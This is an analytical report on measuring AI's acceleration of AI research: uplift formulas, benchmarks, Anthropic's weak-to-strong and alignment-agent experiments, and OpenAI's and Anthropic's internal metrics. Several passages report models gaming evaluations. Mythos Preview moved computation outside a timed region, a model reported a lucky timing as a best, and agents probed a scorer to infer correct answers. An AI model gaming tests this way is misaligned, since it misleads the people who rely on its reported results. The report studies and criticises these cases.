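L is how many times faster the staff work at everything, from meetings to coding, and C is how many times more computing they have for experiments. Doubling both doubles the pace of research, while doubling staff speed alone multiplies it by 1.46. Staff who worked four times as fast would multiply it by about 2.15. Redwood Research attributes about a third of the improvement in AI to larger training runs, which faster staff do not make larger. The overall rate of progress would therefore rise to 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75 times its original level. To double that rate, staff would need to work about 5.3 times as fast.

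Kwa used the same weights but measured only the pace of research, leaving out the third of progress that comes from larger training runs. Staff then need to be only about 3.5 times as fast to double the pace of research, and an uplift of 2.8 makes research 1.77 times as fast. This choice accounts for the whole difference between 3.5 and 5.3. Measuring how fast models improve requires counting the training runs, as Redwood Research does.

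The weights are one possible source of the much larger gap between 5.3 and 40. Redwood Research is unsure of its weight of 0.55 and finds anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table shows how different weights change the result of its formula when the computing available for experiments stays the same.

| Weight on staff speed | Progress, if staff work 4 times as fast | Staff speed needed to double progress |
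|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.1 times faster | 3.7 times |
| 0.55 | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 21 |
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 39 |

Anthropic's statement fits a weight of about 0.25 on staff speed, a little below the range that Redwood Research considers plausible. At that weight, computing would matter about three times as much as staff speed. No good measurement settles the question, because labs have usually added staff and chips together, which makes it hard to tell from their history how much each contributed.

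Diminishing returns could also explain part of the gap. Redwood Research deliberately left them out of its formula, which describes the pace at a single moment. Anthropic wrote that it expected returns to research effort to fall over time, so doubling productivity would produce much less than double the progress. If working faster uses up the easy ideas sooner, a lab that doubled its pace this year could need still faster staff to maintain it. Anthropic was thinking of a sustained doubling, which is harder to reach than a momentary one.

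The two may also mean different things by uplift. Redwood Research distinguishes three meanings of a fourfold uplift: staff work four times as fast at everything; the lab has the equivalent of four times as many staff, which is worth much less; or last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. The third is the easiest for a respondent to imagine and the most likely to count unneeded work, such as extra charts. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's staff were four times as fast at everything. Its low-confidence guess was that they were about 1.55 times as fast overall and 1.75 times as fast at research engineering alone. By its formula, a 1.55-fold speedup makes progress about 1.2 times as fast.

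If a poll answer of four corresponds to working 1.55 times as fast, then an answer of 40 might correspond to working much closer to five times as fast, and much of the disagreement would disappear. Redwood Research allowed that Anthropic's statement could be fair on that reading, but complained that outsiders couldn't tell which reading was right. Anthropic has since published more about the poll, but the estimate of 40 still depends on a weight that the company has not explained.

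Amodei gave a lower figure in February 2026, a month before the poll, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He put the total speedup from coding models at perhaps 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. If he meant the overall pace of progress, his estimate implies, under Redwood Research's formula, that staff were working 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast, which is close to Redwood's own guess. His estimate is also some evidence that Amodei, who expected automated research within a year or two, did not think at the time that AI had already transformed the pace of progress.

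| Source | Uplift it starts from | Uplift needed to double progress | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 4, from the poll | About 40 | An unpublished estimate of how little staff speed adds to progress |
| Redwood Research | About 1.55, its own guess | About 5 | A weight of 0.55 on staff speed, with a third of progress from larger training runs |
| Kwa | About 2.5, from code volume | About 3.5, for research alone | Staff divide their time well, so that the extra code is useful |

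All three leave out growth in computing because they ask how much of the acceleration is due to AI, so the total could be much larger. Kwa put the growth in computing at about three times a year. With a weight of 0.45 on computing, that growth alone makes research about 1.6 times faster each year. If computing grew eightfold over two years while staff became 3.5 times as fast, research would go about five times faster, though AI alone would only just have doubled its speed. A threshold that counts only AI's contribution is a sensible way to detect a feedback loop, but a poor guide to how quickly the rest of the world will have to adapt.

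METR later estimated that by the autumn Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace. If AI caused all of that doubling, Redwood Research's formula implies that staff had become about five times as fast, while Anthropic's April estimate implies about 40 times. Five is much easier to believe, so the result would favor the lower threshold. But METR's range went down to 1.1 times the earlier pace, which is compatible with either threshold.

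## Tests of AI on research tasks

A direct way to test which parts of research a model can do by itself is to give it a piece of research and grade the result. Estimates of how much faster a lab works don't show this. In the narrowest tests, a program can do the grading because there is a known answer or a number to improve. In the most open-ended tests, the model has to find something new that experts would consider worth publishing.

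### Benchmarks with a score

Three public benchmarks test narrow research tasks. In CORE-Bench, an agent must reproduce the results of a published study using the study's code and data. RE-Bench, the set of seven engineering problems that METR included in its 2025 time-horizon study, compares agents with human experts under time limits. In OpenAI's PaperBench, an agent receives a published machine learning paper and must write the code for its experiments from scratch.

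According to Anthropic's June essay, AI systems reproduced about 20% of the results in CORE-Bench in 2024 and came close to the maximum score fifteen months later. The AI news site Aigazine reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78% on the hard version under automatic grading and 95% after people reviewed its work. If so, the automatic grader had wrongly failed about one task in six. Errors of that size can hide the differences between models that score near the maximum.

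Anthropic also used a private set of automated research tasks to rule out danger, since a model that failed them could not be close to replacing researchers. By April 2026 its models had passed the human benchmarks on nearly all of them, and by September Anthropic had stopped running them on new models. It now uses a test called CoBench, which gives a model the company's code, logs and messages as they stood at a past moment and asks it to diagnose a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Claude Mythos 5.1, its newest model at the time, scored below that.

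Failing such tests is stronger evidence about a model's research ability than passing them. A model that can't rerun an existing study is unlikely to manage its own, but being able to rerun one doesn't mean it can choose which study to do next. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) concluded in *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop, that existing benchmarks were not enough to measure or forecast automated AI research.

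### Speeding up a small training program

Anthropic's June essay describes one task from the private set. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it, keeps the changes that help and tries again. As an illustration, the table also shows how long a program that originally took 100 minutes would take after the same speedup.

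| Who did the work | Average speedup | Time left from 100 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled person, in four to eight hours | About 4 times | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | About 3 times | 33 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5 times | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34 times | 3 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 52 times | Under 2 minutes |

Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends on how much waste the starting code contains, and cautions against reading it as a real-world training speedup. Labs have presumably already removed most of the easy waste from their own training code.

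These speedups also don't show that Mythos Preview is 13 times as good as a person. On another task in the set, speeding up a small piece of low-level code, Anthropic equates a fourfold speedup with one hour of skilled work, a 200-fold speedup with eight hours and a 300-fold speedup with 40. Gains on that task come in bursts and then level off. A person given a week with the training program might speed it up far more than fourfold, but Anthropic gives no figure for that. The comparison between models over time is more reliable, because each model faced the same task.

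A model can also raise a score like this by cheating. In some runs, Mythos Preview moved the computation outside the timed part of the program. Anthropic excluded the runs it flagged for problems like this, and people checked the highest scores. In a similar case from ordinary use, the model ran about 160 more experiments after an optimization job, most of them repeats of identical code, and recorded an unusually lucky timing as a new best. This was a failure in the analyze phase, because a careful researcher would have reported the typical time.

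METR, an outside evaluator, tested the same kind of skill before the release of Mythos 5.1. It ran the model on a small version of a public contest in training a language model quickly, and found it markedly better than the Claude models already available. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had optimized the model's training for similar tasks. Even so, there is a strong case that AI is better than skilled people at this sort of work.

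### Agents on an open alignment problem

In Anthropic's second experiment, the agents also had to come up with the ideas. They worked on how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker model. This problem matters for alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a small open model as the teacher and one about eight times larger as the student. The teacher judged which of two chatbot answers was better, often wrongly, and the student learned from those judgments. The measure of success was the share of the performance gap that a training method recovered:

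gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (student trained on correct answers − teacher)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time if trained on correct answers. A method that gets the student to 64.6% recovers 23% of the 20-point gap, and one that gets it to 79.4% recovers 97%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and recovered 23%. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, a total of 800 hours, sharing code and findings through a forum. They recovered 97% for about $18,000. One of their less successful methods, which recovered 75%, kept only the half of the training examples whose labels best matched how the student already grouped similar answers.

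The human researchers tuned known methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones and had much more time. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours in total. But at $150 an hour, the rate a follow-up study paid its human researchers, their time would have cost $16,800 before any computing costs. So the budgets were similar, and the agents did far better.

The 97% is probably somewhat inflated, because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. Agents also worked out correct answers by changing one prediction and seeing whether the score went up. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers disqualified the hacks they detected.

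New problems are a fairer test of the methods. The best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, and even the coding result was twice the human one. The second-best recovered 75% on mathematics but made the student worse at coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, it gained half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as one that had recovered 78%. The method that recovered 97% may therefore never have been tested on the production system.

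People chose the problem, partly because it had a single objective score, and wrote the scoring rule. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction to start from. Without those directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered a little under 70%.

The follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), had better controls. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents never saw the test questions, a monitoring model read their code before it ran, and a method didn't count if it clearly damaged the small model's general abilities. For all ten behaviors, the best method also worked on a test the agents had not optimized for, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

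Anthropic reported that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, compared with 20% for human safety researchers. But the 20% is the average of six people's proposals, while the 85% comes from the best of many attempts in each run. The agents' best method did only about 20% better than the best human proposal. The people had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, which is a severe disadvantage in this kind of work.

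Results in production were also better this time. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. Its work closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Anthropic did not test whether the gains would survive much further training on other tasks. Still, the failure to carry over to production in the first study now looks more like a problem with one method than a general limit.

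### Choosing the next step

Both experiments gave the agents a score to improve. In the third, Anthropic tried to measure judgment more directly. It reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments where the researcher had taken a detour before the session got back on track. It showed various Claude models only the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next.

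A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step. The step from Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, was judged better 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%. In another 127 moments, where the researcher's choice had been strong, the models' steps were judged better only about 20% of the time.

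Much of this pattern comes from how Anthropic selected the moments. If two equally good researchers faced the same decisions, and their good and bad choices were independent, the second would win about 75% of the decisions in the half where the first did worst, because bad choices are easy to beat. In the half where the first did best, the second would win about 25%.

Claude's 64% and 20% are slightly below those figures, but the comparison is rough because Anthropic picked clear detours instead of the worse half of all decisions. A stricter selection would push an equal colleague's scores further apart. So the 64% isn't evidence that Claude chooses better than Anthropic's researchers, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it does. If one decision in five were a detour and the rest were strong, a model with these scores would win about 29% of the time overall. Researchers also don't know at the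 time which decisions are detours.

Using Claude as the judge creates further problems. The judge had information about where the researcher's step had led, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion. On the 129 detours, this helped the model, because the judge was comparing a known mistake with a plausible but untested idea. On the 127 strong moments, hindsight helped the researcher. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* also cites evidence that language-model judges favor their own outputs and change their rankings when the options appear in a different order.

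Anthropic ran the 127-moment test as a check on this bias. The test shows that the judge didn't always pick Claude, but it would easily miss a mild preference for Claude, since the judge could see that the researcher had been right. It would be better to have people compare the proposals without knowing which came from a model, and better still to carry out both proposed steps.

The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number because both models were tested on the same 129 moments. With so few moments, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but could be small. If the judge was a recent Claude model biased toward answers like its own, that bias would also have favored the newer model.

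### Research without a score

Other tests have a model carry out a whole project and submit the paper for peer review. An automated system called AI Scientist-v2 submitted three papers to a 2025 workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. This result is weak evidence because reviewers are inconsistent and papers are easy to generate. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same submissions, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if reviewed again.

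Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. For each submission, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for computing. It could not look up the findings because the submissions were not public. The submissions' original authors graded the agent's two papers on a scale from 1 to 6, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

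The two agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments, which most of the coauthors surveyed beforehand had not expected. The agents' first hypotheses were close to the ones the human authors had started with, but the agents dropped their most ambitious hypotheses within ten hours, after testing them on small or artificial datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

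The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the flaws that the human experts later raised. But the reviewers listed the serious flaws among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable AI reviewer could supply the reward for reinforcement learning on research, which would make open-ended work more like a checkable task. The experiment can't show that such a reviewer exists, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

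This is the best public test of the decide and analyze phases, but it covers only two questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced nearly all the failures. The result describes agents in the summer of 2026, because stronger models were available by the time the paper came out. Kirgis and colleagues planned to test those models. In METR's September tests, Mythos 5.1 also performed below expert level on the tasks that needed the most judgment.

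### Whether progress depends on judgment

Anthropic answers the evidence of weak judgment in its June essay, arguing that ideas that change the whole field, such as the transformer (the design behind today's language models), arrive years apart. In between, it argues, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is very good at that. If so, progress would depend mostly on tools and computing power, and a model with poor judgment could still speed it up enormously.

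The alignment experiments support part of this. The follow-up agents were not very original, and on sycophancy 98% of their methods used one published technique. They succeeded by trying variations, roughly 150 for each behavior. Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea with 30 in which the agent chose its own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. This suggests that, on well-studied problems with good tests, an agent no longer needs a person to give it a direction. It doesn't show that human ideas are useless, because all the runs began with the same survey of published work.

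Trying many ideas is a good substitute for judgment only when each test uses little compute. Training runs took less than two hours in the first study and about 30 minutes in the second. If one idea in 50 works, finding it takes about 50 chip-hours when each test uses one chip for an hour, but 8.4 million when each test uses 1,000 chips for a week. A researcher whose ideas worked one time in ten would save four-fifths of those chip-hours. Good judgment is therefore worth most on large experiments, where a lab is most likely to run short of chips.

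Incremental work also requires more judgment than the argument implies. In explaining why its third experiment mattered, Anthropic wrote that day-to-day research is largely a series of decisions about what to do next. If that is right, judgment is part of routine work and can't be treated as a small, separate share of it. Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed at a decision of this kind, one that required no breakthrough. They gave up on a promising hypothesis without first trying a larger dataset.

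Anthropic's own experience also fits its argument poorly. Its combined measure of model ability rose 1.9 to 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview as it had before. After interviewing the people involved, the company attributed the gains it could identify to specific advances in human research, made without significant help from AI. In September it wrote that the jump looked like a one-time event. Anthropic has kept the details secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the advances were bold ideas or well-chosen small ones.

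The disagreement depends mainly on how much of the work at the leading labs can be scored quickly and cheaply. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. METR suspects that a significant part of the work gives researchers sparser and more expensive feedback than the usual tests do. Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not settle such disputes, because experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

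If most of the work can be scored, Anthropic is right that models with weak judgment could still speed up research a lot, as long as people choose the goals and design the tests. The argument is much less convincing for recursive self-improvement, because the models would have to choose the goals and design the tests themselves. In all three of Anthropic's experiments, people did both.

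## What the labs measured in their own research work

Those experiments used specially prepared tasks, but a lab can also count how many of its researchers' everyday requests to agents turn out well. By November 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all published figures of this kind. At OpenAI and Anthropic, agents were running for more hours than people were working. But the tasks that agents could reliably finish alone were much shorter than benchmark scores would suggest.

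### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines the intern as a system able to do clearly specified research work "under human direction", including jobs that a skilled researcher would need a few days to finish.

The September definition is an easier target than the one Pachocki had described eleven months earlier, which included reliably proposing follow-on experiments. It doesn't require the system to propose anything, and the phrase "under human direction" allows any amount of help. The definition also sets no success rate, so an agent that finished one in five three-day tasks would arguably qualify.

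OpenAI used an AI classifier to measure how often coding agents succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, someone had stepped in at least once. Correcting a file name and fixing a failing approach could each count as one intervention, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the thinking the person did.

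OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome the classifier could establish, a limitation Mink also notes in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 40 clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain. The published success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Tasks with a clear outcome are also easier for an agent to check as it works, so leaving out the others probably inflates the published rate.

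OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by research phase, using a classification from Epoch AI. In January, most of the output was research and infrastructure code. By August, output had grown in every phase, and it had grown notably in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a very small share of the output.

That last finding is weaker than it looks because OpenAI measured output in tokens. An agent can recommend one project over another in a few sentences, while a program to filter data might take thousands of tokens, so agents could influence planning without writing much about it. But OpenAI also wrote that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, which supports the simpler reading that agents do little of the planning.

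Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal channels for technical help also fell, and OpenAI did not think the questions had moved to another channel run by people. This decline is good evidence that agents removed a real delay, and it is more persuasive than most of the charts, because nobody had a target for asking colleagues fewer questions. It concerns troubleshooting, though, which is very different from choosing experiments.

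OpenAI probably reached the goal by its own definition, since its agents carry out well-defined research tasks under its researchers' direction. But its evidence doesn't establish that the agents meet Pachocki's description, because it includes no measure of how often they propose a useful next experiment. The claim about tasks lasting a few days also has little support, since the longest tasks OpenAI discussed in detail would take a person a day or less.

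### Why agent-workdays don't measure speed

The best-known number in OpenAI's announcement was 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. OpenAI added up its agents' running time, counted every eight hours as a workday, and compared the total with the hours of its research staff, including managers and people who build infrastructure. Before June, the agents' total was lower than the staff's.

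Agent-workdays measure how long agents run, regardless of what they accomplish. If a researcher starts four agents and each runs for six hours, that counts as three agent-workdays, even if all four pursue ideas that fail. An agent that spends ten minutes finding a bug that would have spoiled a week of experiments adds about 0.02 agent-workdays. A new model that did the same work in half the time would halve the figure, and one that got stuck in loops would raise it.

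The number could also understate the agents' contribution, because models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Jungco (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times the working time produces 3.1 times the scientific output.

*An apple picking model for AI R and D* proposes that one agent can be as good as one person on an optimization problem, but that adding a second agent helps less than adding a second person. It roughly estimates that agents in March 2026 could make about as much progress on such a problem as a month of professional effort would. After that, more of the same kind of work would bring little, because the agents would already have made the improvements they could find.

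People also have to keep up with what the agents produce. At Anthropic, Wilmers and colleagues found that interactive agents ran for six hours for every hour employees worked in August. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Staff responded by taking on new work, building tools to keep track of the agents. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person, and that the median employee was spending 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier.

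Anthropic's ratio of six to one is about twice OpenAI's, but that doesn't mean its research goes twice as fast. Anthropic counted interactive agents and compared them with employees' hours, while OpenAI looked only at its research organization. Even if both had used the same definitions, the company with the higher ratio might have slower agents or tolerate more failed attempts.

Spending has the same weakness as a measure. The median OpenAI researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of model time a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million a year. By November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) was reporting use of up to $23,000 a day. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than these prices. Few university groups could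 afford such amounts, which limits who could copy the approach. Mink argues that early access to new models and large budgets for running them could compound a lab's lead.

OpenAI's count of experiments is a more direct measure of research. In August, the number per active experimenter reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025, having risen along with the use of coding agents. But OpenAI's computing power also grew a great deal over that period, which would allow more experiments with or without agents. OpenAI made no comparison with researchers who worked without agents, so the effect of agents can't be separated from the effect of added computing power.

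Chips may have been the scarcer resource. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, one of its latest models, after early evidence of dangerous hacking ability. In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by 59%. Allocation to other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. Researchers found other uses for most of these chips within days, whereas more should have stood idle if they had been short of ideas or working code. Some of the substitute experiments may have been worth less, however.

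If that is right, adding agents will speed up research mainly by making each experiment better. OpenAI similarly warned that the pace of progress would probably not keep up with its usage figures, because the tasks that agents can't do will take up more of researchers' time and computing power may become a tighter limit.

### The jagged frontier

OpenAI published a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on 18 November. "Jagged frontier" means that AI does well at some tasks and badly at others that seem no harder. The new figures covered tasks that agents completed without human intervention, so they are stricter than the September success rates.

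Agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. These figures and the success rates by task length in the table below come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

The gap casts some doubt on the idea that AI has already taken over the coding part of research. Agents can write most of a company's code and still fail at three out of four tasks in a difficult part of the codebase, because staff fix or redo the failed work before anyone merges it. Reliability also matters more in some jobs than others. If an agent that watches training runs misses one serious fault in five, a large run could waste a lot of computing before a person notices.

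The last two columns of the table convert OpenAI's rates into horizons, using the formula METR fits to its own tasks. The calculation treats the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale.

| Month in 2026 | Success on 2–4 hour tasks | Success on 4–8 hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | About 50 minutes | About 13 minutes |
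| October | 46% | 35% | About 2 hours 15 minutes | About 16 minutes |

Two points always fit this formula perfectly, so the fit is no evidence that the formula is right. The 80% horizons are especially rough, because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data. By these rough estimates, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is slower than the doubling every 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues found on METR's tasks, but still fast.

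The 80% horizon hardly changed. Success nearly tripled on the longer tasks and doubled on the shorter ones, so the curve became flatter. One would expect this if many of the remaining failures had little to do with task length. An agent might lack access to a system or misunderstand a vague request as easily on a ten-minute task as on a six-hour one.

On the same rough curve, an agent working alone in October would complete a task of three working days about one time in six. If OpenAI's claim about its intern is true, much of the intern's success must come from the people directing it. Such a system is still useful, because a researcher who checks in twice on a three-day task saves most of three days. But a lab could not leave it alone with a project.

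### Naam's comparison

Three days after OpenAI's follow-up, the writer Ramez Naam used these figures to estimate how far benchmark forecasts were from what agents managed inside the companies. Naam took a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and converted it into the time horizon that METR would probably measure for such a model. Naam then divided this by the horizon that the company's own data imply, with both horizons set at 80% success.

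For Google, Naam used figures from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, the document that accompanied the model's release.

| Benchmark-based forecast, at 80% success | Compared with OpenAI's internal horizon | Compared with Google's |
|---|---|---|
| The same models' index scores, converted to METR horizons | 33 times as long | 41 times |
| The best models on 1 September, converted the same way | 133 | 177 |
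| The original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |

The conversion gives a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. Dividing that by 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes and nine minutes. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes in the rough calculation above, so the OpenAI side of the comparison seems sound.

The 26.7 hours on the other side come from the conversion, not from a METR measurement. METR's November results suggest an 80% horizon of about five and a half hours for the best models, so Naam's estimate for 1 September looks about five times too long. The ratios of 133 and 177 are therefore probably far too high.

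The ratios of 33 and 41 are better supported. Five and a half hours is about 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes and 36 times Google's nine. Two different methods therefore give a gap of roughly 30 to 40 times, and one uses METR's results without the index.

In an addendum, Naam considers the objections that the index might not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic might simply be far ahead, and that some tasks in the company data are impossible. The check against METR's own results largely answers the first objection. A large lead for Anthropic would help explain the ratios of 133 and 177, which use the best models from any company, but not the smaller ratios, which compare like with like.

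The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. METR builds its tasks so that a skilled person can finish them, but researchers regularly ask for things that can't work, because the idea is wrong or the data don't exist. If 15% of requests fail whatever the agent does, it has to succeed at 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall. On a curve like METR's, this cuts the apparent 80% horizon to a fifth of its real length, but the 50% horizon only to about two-thirds. If 20% of requests were impossible, no agent could reach 80%.

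The choice of 80% therefore explains much of the gap. At 50%, METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the two and a quarter hours that OpenAI's figures imply.

The human times may also differ. METR measures how long newcomers to a project take, and in its own comparison they took 5 to 18 times as long as experienced staff. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long one of the company's own researchers would need, this difference alone would shrink a 33-fold gap to between about two- and sevenfold. If some requests were also impossible, the gap could disappear. Nobody outside the company can tell how the classifier makes its estimates, and a model's estimates of human times could be far too high or too low.

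So Naam's ratios are weak evidence that METR has mismeasured what models can do. They are much stronger evidence against reading METR's chart as a forecast of how long agents can work unattended in a lab, because real research includes vague requests and ideas that fail, and the people delegating the work are experts. If the 50% horizon of agents inside OpenAI starts at two and a quarter hours in October 2026 and doubles every five months, it would reach a month in about spring 2029, compared with late summer 2027 on METR's trend.

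That later date could easily be wrong by a year or more. The success rates depend on which tasks researchers delegate, and those choices change as agents improve. If researchers give a better model harder problems, the success rate within a group of tasks will rise more slowly than the model's ability. Even the later date would be soon enough to support much of what insiders expected, but it fits poorly with forecasts of full automation within a year.

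### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's research automation index, published in September 2026, measures how much of each kind of work Claude was doing rather than its success rates. Anthropic also published separate measures of how well it oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power. The Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) explains how Anthropic built the index.

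Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the narrowest level. Claude investigated how staff did the work in these categories and how much AI was involved. A separate copy of Claude then rated the level of automation in each category on a scale from Epoch AI.

The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). In between, AI goes from assisting to collaborating to leading the work. At AL4, AI can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise, and at AL5 no person needs to step in.

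In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or higher. Claude did none of the work with full autonomy.

Recursive self-improvement in the strict sense requires full autonomy. Amodei's September claim that it was starting to happen therefore fits the index only if he meant that AI was doing a growing share of the work under human supervision.

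Some of the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may come from the cut-offs between levels. Suppose that in February, Claude did 70% of the work in each of 100 categories, and a category needed 75% to count as led by AI. If Claude's share rose to 80% in every category by August, the index would go from zero to 100%, although Claude would be doing only a seventh more than before. The real categories are surely more spread out, but the share of categories above a cut-off can still rise much more than Claude's share of the work. The average level across all categories would be a steadier guide.

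The 26% figure also depends on how the categories are weighted. Fixing failed data jobs might involve hundreds of tasks a month, while choosing the design of the next large model might involve one. If every task has equal weight, the index mostly reflects routine work. Weighting by staff hours would give a different figure, and weighting by the value of the decisions would probably give a lower one.

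Even with a good weighting, the index wouldn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If the work that Claude leads used to take 26% of the staff's time and now took none, their work as a whole would be only 1.35 times faster, by Amdahl's law. Any larger speedup would have to come from work that people and Claude do together, and the index groups tasks that AI makes slightly quicker with tasks that it makes ten times quicker.

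The list of tasks also has a gap, because Anthropic drew it up from July records while the mix of work was changing fast. Staff were spending more of their time overseeing agents and building tools to do so. An index that keeps an old list will leave out new human work of this kind, and so overstate the share of work AI has taken over. Updating the list would fix this but make each month's figure harder to compare with the last.

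The most obvious weakness is that Claude rated Claude's own work. Using Epoch AI's scale helps, because Anthropic did not choose the levels to suit its results. But the rater worked from evidence that another copy of Claude had gathered, so the two copies could share the same mistakes. For example, if Claude tends to credit itself with ideas that a researcher supplied in conversation, a separate copy may not correct the error. People who did the work could rate a random sample of the tasks, and 200 tasks would be enough to estimate a share of 26% to within about six percentage points.

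### Success rates for Claude's sessions

Anthropic had reported in June, in *When AI builds itself*, that Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks staff gave it in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Here too, Claude judged whether the tasks had succeeded.

The 76% is far higher than the 35% that OpenAI later reported for tasks of four to eight hours, but the two figures measure different things. OpenAI counted only tasks that agents finished without help, whereas a person in a working session can correct the model several times and still get a good result. Open-ended tasks also aren't necessarily long. If OpenAI had included tasks in which a person intervened, its rate for the longer tasks could have been about twice as high, since more than half of the earlier successes had involved help.

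A judge that reads a session's record can check whether the code ran and whether the researcher seemed satisfied, but not whether the conclusion held up a month later. This matters most for open-ended work, where a convincing but false explanation of an odd result would look like a success.

The increase is more informative than the level, provided that the same judge rated both months. If the judge approved 95% of real successes and wrongly approved 20% of failures, a measured rise from 26% to 76% would mean that the true success rate had risen from about 8% to 75%. But some of the measured increase probably came from researchers learning which requests Claude handles well and how to word them.

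### Grading one's own milestone

OpenAI set the research intern goal, defined it, chose the data, supplied the classifier and announced the result. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had met the goal according to its own metrics. Each of these steps left OpenAI some freedom. The definition became easier to meet between October 2025 and September 2026, and the success rates left out uncertain cases. Nothing suggests that OpenAI invented its figures, but with this much freedom it could have announced success at almost any point in the summer of 2026.

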